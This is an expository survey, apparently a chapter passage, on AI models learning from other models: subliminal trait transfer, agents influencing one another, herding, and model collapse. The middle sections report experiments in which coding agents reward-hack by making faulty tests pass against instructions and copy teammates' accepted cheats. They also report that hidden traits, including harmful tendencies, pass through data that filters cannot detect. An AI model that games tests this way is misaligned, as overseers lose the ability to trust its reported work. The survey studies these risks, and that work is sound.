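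Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated the average change that a system prompt, such as one about cats, made in the teacher's activity, and found that training gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers, almost no preference passed to the student, even though the system prompt remained. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its new preference. This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to the original model never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to students.

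Hadley and Gultepe, however, found that in two other models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without the matching vector. The researchers had derived that vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the system prompt, so it may have been the wrong one to look for. But that is less likely to explain why they also failed to reproduce the preference by training a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers. How well a single vector describes the change may depend on the model.

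Their other main result suggests that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the weights rather than a meaningful association. An example of a meaningful one is that a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which should weaken meaningful associations and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Accidental associations would also explain why the starting weights have to match, since another model would have different ones.

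Liu and colleagues describe the process as drift along a trait direction. For each number sequence, they calculate a preference gap:

gap = log P(sequence | prompt with the trait) − log P(sequence | neutral prompt).

For sequences that the teacher wrote under the trait prompt, the average gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's answers under the two prompts. It is therefore positive whenever the trait changes the answers. A sequence's gap only weakly predicted its immediate effect on the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But over 200 steps, groups of sequences with larger gaps moved the student much further towards the trait, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 across ten groups. This resembles the weak but lasting alignment in the digit network.

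They also tested whether the drift causes the behaviour by adding a penalty that kept the student from moving far in that direction. In Qwen, the share of owl answers fell from 30.7 to 1.7 percent and the share of harmful answers from 29.5 to 6.4 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. This is good evidence that the drift causes the behaviour, although some Llama students drifted without changing their behaviour. The penalty works only for traits the developer already knows to look for.

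The drift and steering-vector accounts are largely compatible, because in both, the student moves gradually in one direction. They differ on whether a single vector is enough to describe the result.

Passing on a trait usually takes thousands of examples, and Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and measured how much of it the student recovered. A few hundred sequences were enough for almost perfect recovery when the student saw the teacher's full probabilities, but tens of thousands were not enough when it saw only the written numbers. Each written number is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so most of the extra data averages out this randomness.

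### How reliable the effect is

In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría published *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. OpenAI no longer offers the training service that the original study used for GPT-4.1, so they worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered answers, repeated the training with five random seeds, and compared the results with those of control students.

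Preferences for eagles, pandas and phoenixes passed to Qwen students slightly more strongly than in the original study. But students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the controls. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

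Training also disrupted the Qwen students in other ways. Only about half of their replies about animals were valid one-word answers, down from 99 percent. The study did not test harmful tendencies, but Liu and colleagues did. Harmful answers were common among their Qwen students but made up only 0.6 percent of their Llama students' answers.

The effect is probably less stable than it appears across five seeds, because all five students for a given trait trained on the same data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that new data from the same teacher changed the result much more than repeating the training did. Results also vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues' Qwen student chose cats 91 percent of the time, whereas Liu and colleagues' students, based on the same model, averaged 6.5 percent.

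Whether a trait transfers depends heavily on the training method. Nearly all these experiments used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8 throughout, so some of their failures to find transfer, perhaps including Ministral's, might not occur at another rank.

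Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. The evidence is strong for the open language models they tested, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. But the digit networks acquired their teacher's skill through ordinary training without LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its service used LoRA to train GPT-4.1.

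### What this means for developers

When developers train a new model on an older one's output, both models often start from the same base model, which is when traits pass most easily. Developers usually check the data for harmful or incorrect answers. These checks are useful, but a number sequence or a correct piece of code can pass them all and still transmit a trait.

Inspecting the data more closely doesn't help much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with the trait from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Hadley and Gultepe examined how a model's internal activity responded to data from prompted teachers and found no sign of the trait. A dataset that looks clean is therefore weak evidence that the teacher had no unwanted traits.

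If developers record which model wrote each part of the training data and which base model that model came from, they can identify which student models are at risk when they discover a fault in the teacher. They can also use a teacher from a different model family than the student, which makes transfer much less likely.

Developers still need to test the student, preferably against a control trained on similar data from a model without the suspected trait. The result can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one set of Qwen students under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". These students named the wolf as their favourite animal in 97.9 percent of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have missed the preference.

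Tests detect only the traits that someone thought to test for, which is one reason Cloud and colleagues also recommend monitoring models' internal workings. According to Nature Asia, they acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits. The researchers gave teachers strong preferences and trained each student on only one teacher's output, whereas commercial training data usually comes from many sources. How often traits pass accidentally between commercial models is unknown.

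## How AI agents influence one another at work

AI agents that work together can change one another's behaviour without retraining. When an agent reads a teammate's message, a shared file or a list of what others have chosen, that text becomes part of its context and can change how it acts.

When one agent influences another, the effect is often only a reaction to text in the context, and it ends when that text is gone. The effect counts as learning if it outlasts the exchange that caused it and carries over to new tasks. The learner is then usually an agent together with its notes, or a group together with its shared files. Agents can pick up false beliefs and bad habits this way as easily as useful knowledge.

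### Passing on what one agent found out

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much agents gain from one another's notes. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, in which an agent could earn up to five marks per attempt. In one arrangement, one agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents made one attempt each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. The layout changed every time, so a note was useful only if it contained a general rule.

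The notes helped a great deal. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 marks with no information and 4.12 in the later attempts of a chain. A single agent with its full history averaged 4.57. For most of the six models, a chain of eight agents finished with about the same score as a single agent had after four attempts.

Liu also traced how the rest of the knowledge was lost. In the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the chain averaged 1.65 marks and the single agent 4.24. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, the average was 4.29, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. When agents still received only a short note, but its writer could consult the complete record, the average was 3.47. About 70 percent of the loss therefore came from writing each note from only the previous note and the latest attempt. A writer with so little information cannot identify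 a rule that takes several attempts to discover.

Mistakes in notes tend to last. False statements were rare in GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, but the next writer repeated them 60 percent of the time and corrected them 16 percent of the time. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that explored a simulated island for 30 hours and kept notes. Some then did worse than newcomers, probably because their notes contained false beliefs. The notes also contained useful skills, since one agent got worse at building towers after the researchers erased a technique from its notes.

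The clearest case of agents learning from others comes from *Who Remembers What?* (2026), in which agents pooled their experience in a shared memory. The researchers then stopped adding to the memory and gave the agents new tasks. Only other agents' experience could help an agent with a kind of task it had never met, and on these tasks three of the four memories tested raised success rates by 6.9 to 8.6 percentage points.

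### When a teammate's cheating succeeds

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass. Such cheating is reward hacking, but unlike the cases in live training, it involved no change to the models' weights.

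When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, labelled "accepted" if they had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. To account for this, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the records.

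| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't read it. None of them had seen anyone else cheat.

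Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats also cheated. The 34 percent figure is hard to interpret because the acceptance sentence alone had produced a similar rate.

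Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission, which fits the effect of that sentence. But an agent can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats. Both explanations are probably right.

The cheating carried over to a new task within the same conversation, but there is little evidence that it survived a handover to a new agent. Vaid gave agents a second problem, this time with nothing in the shared record. When it followed in the same conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had met an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

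Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

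An honest teammate's warning worked best when it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

About four fifths of the agents in these experiments were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking of models using different problems and ways of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, cheated 85 percent of the time after seeing ten submissions from a cheating agent, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1 percent of the time. The cheating agent ran on a small open model, so agents can pick up bad habits from agents running on much weaker models.

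### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also settle on shared habits without anyone proposing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds.

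Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had no preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. On their first turn, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51 percent of the time, a statistically even split. But they reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. After the opposite sequence, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third turn, M's overall share was 56 percent, and later agents saw M succeed more often and copied it. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this bias.

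In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that such biases strengthen in larger groups. For one pair of words that single GPT-4o agents chose about equally often, the share of groups settling on the favoured word rose from 63 percent to 100 percent as the groups grew. With another pair, groups of six or more Llama agents tended to settle on the word that a lone agent was less likely to choose.

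A natural example comes from agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions in mid-2026. They discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to pass questions and answers to one another. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything that later agents learned from earlier ones had to come from the pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that the agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to what they could see. For two competing ways of writing something, A and B, they use the formula

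chance of writing A = a + (1 − a − b) × s,

where s is the share of A already on the page, a is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the chance of writing B when only A is visible.

If each new group of agents sees only the previous group's work, the average share of A moves towards a/(a + b), which depends only on the agents' own habits. Each new group's distance from that value is, on average, 1 − a − b times the previous group's, so the effect of an accidental start fades at a rate set by those habits. For typographic habits, such as capital letters, a + b averaged 0.28, so only 19 percent of the original distance would remain after five groups (0.72⁵). For names invented on the wiki, a + b averaged 0.09, and 62 percent would remain.

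The copying was useful to the agents because it gave newcomers a common vocabulary and led them to the pages where others had left help. But this cooperation made the results less informative for the people running the test. De Marzo and colleagues also warn that whoever writes on such a page first can steer the agents that follow.

### Herds that don't turn back

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues asked, among other things, whether groups of agents recover from a bad start. They adapted a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. In the new version, each agent saw the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

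For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without information about the others' choices, revealing which songs the model preferred. In eight worlds, 720 agents chose one after another and could see how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. The last eight worlds were the same except that the most recommended songs came first. All the worlds began with no recommendations, so differences between worlds with the same setup had to come from chance and from how agents reacted to earlier choices.

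Chance mattered far more when agents could see the counts. When popular songs were listed first, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by 2.4 percentage points on average, more than the average song's share of 2.1 percent (1/48). Without counts, the difference between two groups of the same size was about 0.3 points.

The table shows how well two things predicted a song's popularity: its popularity when agents chose independently, and its popularity among the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

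| Who chose | Random order: independent choices / first 30 | Popular songs first: independent choices / first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 / 0.87 | 0.34 / 0.93 |

Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by checking whether the second half of the recommendations in each world matched independent preferences better than the first half. The human groups corrected themselves in 15 of 16 worlds. The agents corrected themselves in some worlds and moved further from independent preferences in others. When popular songs came first, the agents' average change was close to zero.

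The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. More capable models also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs were first. The 13 models don't include the newest ones, which may herd less. Songs are also a matter of taste, so there was no correct answer that could have limited the herding.

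### Dividing the work and debating it

Teams of agents can also do much better than one agent, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same tools and the same total computation. In one kind, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. In another, the agents debated over several rounds until they reached consensus. The table shows average success rates for four of the six sets of tasks.

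| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Agents can easily split financial analysis into parts, such as reading company filings and searching the news, and work on them at the same time. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, so the teams spent much of their effort on messages about work that one agent could have done directly.

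Debate can help agents correct one another, but it can also lead them into error. Hashemi and colleagues cite one study in which debate made answers more factual and another in which agents abandoned correct answers. In a third, agreement among mistaken peers hurt more than agreement among correct peers helped. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that debate doesn't reliably beat asking a single model several times and taking the most common answer.

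Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave business problems to single agents and to teams built from the same model. The teams' proposals served the business goals better but followed the developer's behaviour guidelines less closely. Some agents refused to take part, and their teammates stopped emailing them.

### Checks and varied models

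Shared work helps most when a check from outside the group can expose its errors. In Liu's worlds, a misleading note led to a poor score. In Vaid's teams, the outside check was faulty and approved the cheating, so Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

A checker within the team is less dependable. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, coordination failures caused much less extra work in teams with a coordinator than in teams whose agents worked separately (a factor of 4.4, compared with 17.2), but the difference in failed tasks was far smaller. Hu and colleagues found that a separate reviewer let fewer cheats through but also rejected some honest solutions. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, simple reviews did not make teams perform as well as single agents.

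Using different models should help, as combining several teachers does, because they are less likely to share a weakness. The evidence is indirect, because the naming game, the song experiment and Vaid's networks each used copies of a single model at a time. Hu and colleagues also showed that cheating can pass between different models. A mixed team would benefit most if some members resisted the cheat and told the others. In one of Vaid's experiments with unlabelled work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from a teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

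## What happens when models train on model output for generations

A student model that trains once on a teacher's output can do very well. But when the student's output trains another model, whose output trains the next, each model makes small errors that its successor cannot distinguish from facts about the world. Over generations, this can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety.

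Researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, use it for error that grows without limit, and list three other uses. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that authors sometimes switch definitions within a single paper. A model whose error doubles and then stays there hasn't collapsed in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense, even if it no longer produces rare cases.

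### How the errors build up

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error. The main one is that samples are limited. Suppose a disease appears in one of every 1,000 medical notes, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 notes to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, a successor that learns only from these notes will never mention it, and neither will later models trained the same way. Because a kind of note that disappears can't return, only one kind will be left if the chain continues long enough.

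Models are also limited in what they can represent. A single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults together will give a high probability to heights in between, which few people in the group have. Finally, training may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

The normal distribution shows how quickly sampling error can add up. Suppose each generation fits a normal curve to n samples from the previous one by maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. This method takes the variance to be the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, the estimate is slightly too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the expected shrinkage in one fit as a factor of (n − 1)/n, so after g generations

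expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^g × original variance.

With n = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500. Rare values are lost fastest. At the start, about one sample in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. With 37 percent of the variance left and the mean unchanged, only about one in 2.8 million would exceed that same value.

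Dividing by n − 1 when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease leave only 75 percent of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most chains, while a few chains with enormous variance keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single chain. The average across chains is of little use to developers of large language models, who can't afford to train many chains.

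### Replacing old data or keeping them

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then training each later generation on text the previous one had written. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Without any of the original data, the models lost some performance, going "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also had a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

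Most of the later models' text was more predictable than before, but some of it was text the original model would never have written. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse in such experiments came from discarding the old data. They argue that developers usually add to their data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. To compare the two practices, they trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the new stories joined the old ones, the models did as well as before or slightly better. A larger dataset alone did not explain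 this, because models that trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so what protected the models was a fixed reference, which didn't have to come from people.)

They also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the squared error of the first model, which trained on real data. Each later model trains on labels from its predecessor, with fresh random noise. If these labels are all the data it has, the noise adds another c to the error in every generation. If data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much. Squaring this gives an addition of c/i², and after g generations

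error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) < c × π²/6,

because the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of c. In the middle column, generation i trains on i batches, all of them newly produced by the latest model.

| Generation | New batch replaces the old data | Growing dataset, all from the latest model | New batch joins the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
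| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that in linear regression, replacement leads to collapse and accumulation prevents it with probability one, not just on average.

Accumulating data limits the damage in this setting, but the synthetic data still do harm. A model trained only on the first batch would have an error of c, while training on all the accumulated data raises the error to as much as 1.64c. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) finds the same for estimating an average, where using only the original data works better than weighting all the data equally.

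### Adding new human data

The web also keeps gaining human writing, mixed with AI text and usually without labels. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case for normal distributions. Each batch contains some real and some synthetic samples, and the model fits everything collected so far without knowing which is which. They proved that its estimates approach the truth exactly when the following sum, taken over all batches, is infinite:

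Σ (real share of the batch) × (batch's share of all data so far).

With batches of equal size, batch t makes up roughly 1/t of the data. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1 percent. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A rate like 1/ln t works, but 1/√t is too fast.

This may take an impractical amount of data. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls about as fast as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. If the synthetic share α is above half, the squared error falls in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)), where N is the total number of samples. Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when all of it is real, 32 times as much when 90 percent is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99 percent is. Removing synthetic data would therefore help most when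 it makes up more than half of each batch and some real data is still coming in.

In classification, the usual method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Amin and colleagues also showed that this method can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, even on the simple task of finding a cut-off point on a line. Other algorithms can still learn the right rule as long as that share is below 100 percent, though the proof ignores how much computation they need.

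Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is generally considered irreversible. That is true of a chain of models that has lost information and has no outside source to recover it from. But in Turgeman and Tirer's simulations with 90 percent synthetic data, the error rose by 25 percent and then fell as real samples kept arriving.

Experiments with image generators partly agree with the theory. Turgeman and Tirer repeatedly trained a generator on a pool of real and generated pictures. Its images became better than at the start every time the new data included real pictures, but never when the new data was all generated. When the synthetic share was high, though, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each generation trained only on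 fresh real samples and output from the current model. When only 10 percent of that data was real, the output drifted further from the truth over time. Turgeman and Tirer kept the old data, which probably explains some of the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

### When accumulation fails

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood more generally and proved that accumulating data across generations prevents collapse, even as the real share of the data approaches zero, if small changes in a model's settings cause only small changes in its predictions. The number of samples per generation needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations.

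Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models without this smoothness that collapse at the second generation even though the real data are still in the training set, so keeping the real data doesn't by itself guarantee against collapse. In one example, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but allows a tiny chance of a number between 2 and 3, and one such number may appear in the data it generates for the second model. The second model can then make its data far more probable by placing an extremely sharp spike on that number, and it gives the spike much more weight than the first model did. Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and think that neural networks mostly meet the smoothness conditions, at least approximately.

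A more practical exception occurs when researchers select variables before fitting a model. In genetics, they may start with thousands of possible predictors and keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, tested this on a dataset of 71 observations and 4,088 genes. As each generation's model supplied the labels for the next, the selection drifted away from the genes that would have been selected using the real labels. Once a relevant gene has been dropped, better fitting can't make up for the loss. Accumulating data across generations helps only if relevant variables still rank above irrelevant ones in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, more of the same data will reinforce the error.

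In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, accumulation also worked less well for pictures of faces. Error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Training on generated data can sometimes make the data more structured. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which generations of learners settle on a stable, structured dataset. This is a reason to doubt that models always get worse when trained on model output, but it is weak evidence about commercial systems because the networks are much simpler than language models.

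### Many models that learn from one another

All these results concern a single chain, but real models may train on output from many others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such arrangements as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. A stable source is one that never updates, either a supply of natural data or a model that has stopped training. Every other model replaces its training data in each round. Wu and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

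One of their examples has six models:

| Model | Trains in each round on output from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (stable) | no |
| 2 | none (stable) | no |
| 3 | models 1 and 2 | no |
| 4 | itself | yes |
| 5 | models 2 and 4 | yes |
| 6 | model 3 | no |

Model 4 degrades because nothing corrects its errors. Model 5 also collapses, even though it has a stable source in model 2. If it takes half of its data from model 4, it picks up half of model 4's deviation from the truth, and therefore a quarter of model 4's squared error. Because model 4's error grows without limit, model 5's does too. Model 6 trains on only synthetic data but doesn't collapse, because its data trace back to stable sources.

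A learning model is isolated if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source. A learning model collapses if and only if it is isolated or a path leads to it from an isolated model. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a broad class of other statistical models.

The condition also applies to the single chains. A model that trains only on its own latest output is isolated, so it collapses. If datasets accumulate instead, each saved one acts as a stable source.

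Adding more models doesn't help if none of them has a stable source. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models counteracts the narrowing. But in another of Wu and colleagues' examples, three models that learn only from one another all collapse. A fourth model that learns from one of the three and from natural data also collapses, however large its share of natural data.

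This is consistent with Turgeman and Tirer's finding that any fixed share of real data is enough, because the synthetic data in their setting come from the model itself, which improves as real data arrive. The fourth model instead gets its synthetic data from a source that gets worse forever. The decline can be extremely slow, since a model that takes 1 percent of its data from an isolated model picks up only a ten-thousandth of that model's squared error. In practice, a developer would probably notice that the source had become useless and stop using it.

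### How checking changes the result

Filtering out wrong answers helps a student model avoid its teacher's errors, and it can also protect a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. A program's tests, a proof checker or a reliable judge can add information from outside the chain, even if they only accept or reject answers.

Suppose the average height in a population is 170 cm, but a model estimates it at 172 cm. The model generates guesses around 172 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and a checker accepts those within 2 cm of the true average. About 34 percent pass, and they average 170.2 cm. If the next model trains on these and generates guesses with the same spread, the average of its accepted guesses will be off by only about 0.01 cm. The accepted guesses reveal the true average even though the checker never states it.

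The guesses have to vary enough for the checker to correct them. With a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the guesses would pass, but they would still average 171.6. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove a similar result for linear regression. Some randomness in the generated answers can reduce error, but too much increases it. If the check is strict enough relative to that randomness, each round of training shrinks the initial error by a constant factor. But a stricter check leaves fewer examples to learn from. When training updates only some of a model's weights, error can first fall and then rise as the check gets stricter.

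The checker's errors pass into the result. If the checker in the height example accepted guesses between 169 and 173, repeated training would settle on 171. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) identifies the checker's bias as one factor in whether checking helps.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested training small language models on synthetic data that had been checked. Their method, KITE, uses a model's failures to identify the skills it lacks, then has the model write new problems that need those skills. It keeps problems on which the model's answers disagree moderately, since these are likely to be neither too easy nor too hard. A stronger outside model checks the answers, and each new generation trains on all the data so far. The table gives average scores on four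 tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Further training | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.10 | 59.54 |
| Human data | 71.92 | 60.70 |
| Self-Instruct, another synthetic-data method | 71.45 | 60.04 |
| KITE | 72.86 | 61.52 |

Both synthetic methods improved on the starting model, and KITE did better than human data. The differences were small, about one or two points. Some of the improvement probably came from the stronger model that checked the answers, but all the synthetic methods used the same checker, so the comparison between them is fair.

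Luo and colleagues also found that an average can hide declines on some kinds of problems. After Llama-3-8B trained on accumulated synthetic data, it got better at some kinds it was already good at, such as those about money, and worse at some it was weak at, such as algebra. They suggest that a model writing its own exercises produces too many of the kind it can already solve.

### AI text on the web and deployed models

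The share of web text generated by AI is uncertain. Wu and colleagues say that a significant share of web-scraped data is AI-generated but give no figure. They cite evidence that AI output has also entered benchmark datasets and the work of crowd workers whom researchers hired for human judgments. The share is hard to measure because, as Turgeman and Tirer note, the problem of reliably detecting generated content is still unsolved.

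Deployed models show no sign of late collapse. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models are still improving dramatically, even though developers commonly train them on web data without first removing AI output. The theory offers several explanations: developers keep old data, people keep producing new writing, and checks remove many errors.

Early collapse is harder to rule out, because a model can lose rare knowledge while its average scores rise. None of the experiments described here tested successive versions of a commercial model for this. Researchers could test each version on the same obscure facts, uncommon languages and unusual writing styles. If performance fell, they would still need to know what had changed in the training data, which developers seldom disclose.

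## How a biased AI makes people more biased

If a model learns a slight bias from people's answers and strengthens it, people who work with the model may pick up the stronger bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested both steps in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They use "bias" to mean a systematic error, such as calling faces sad too often.

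### From people to a network

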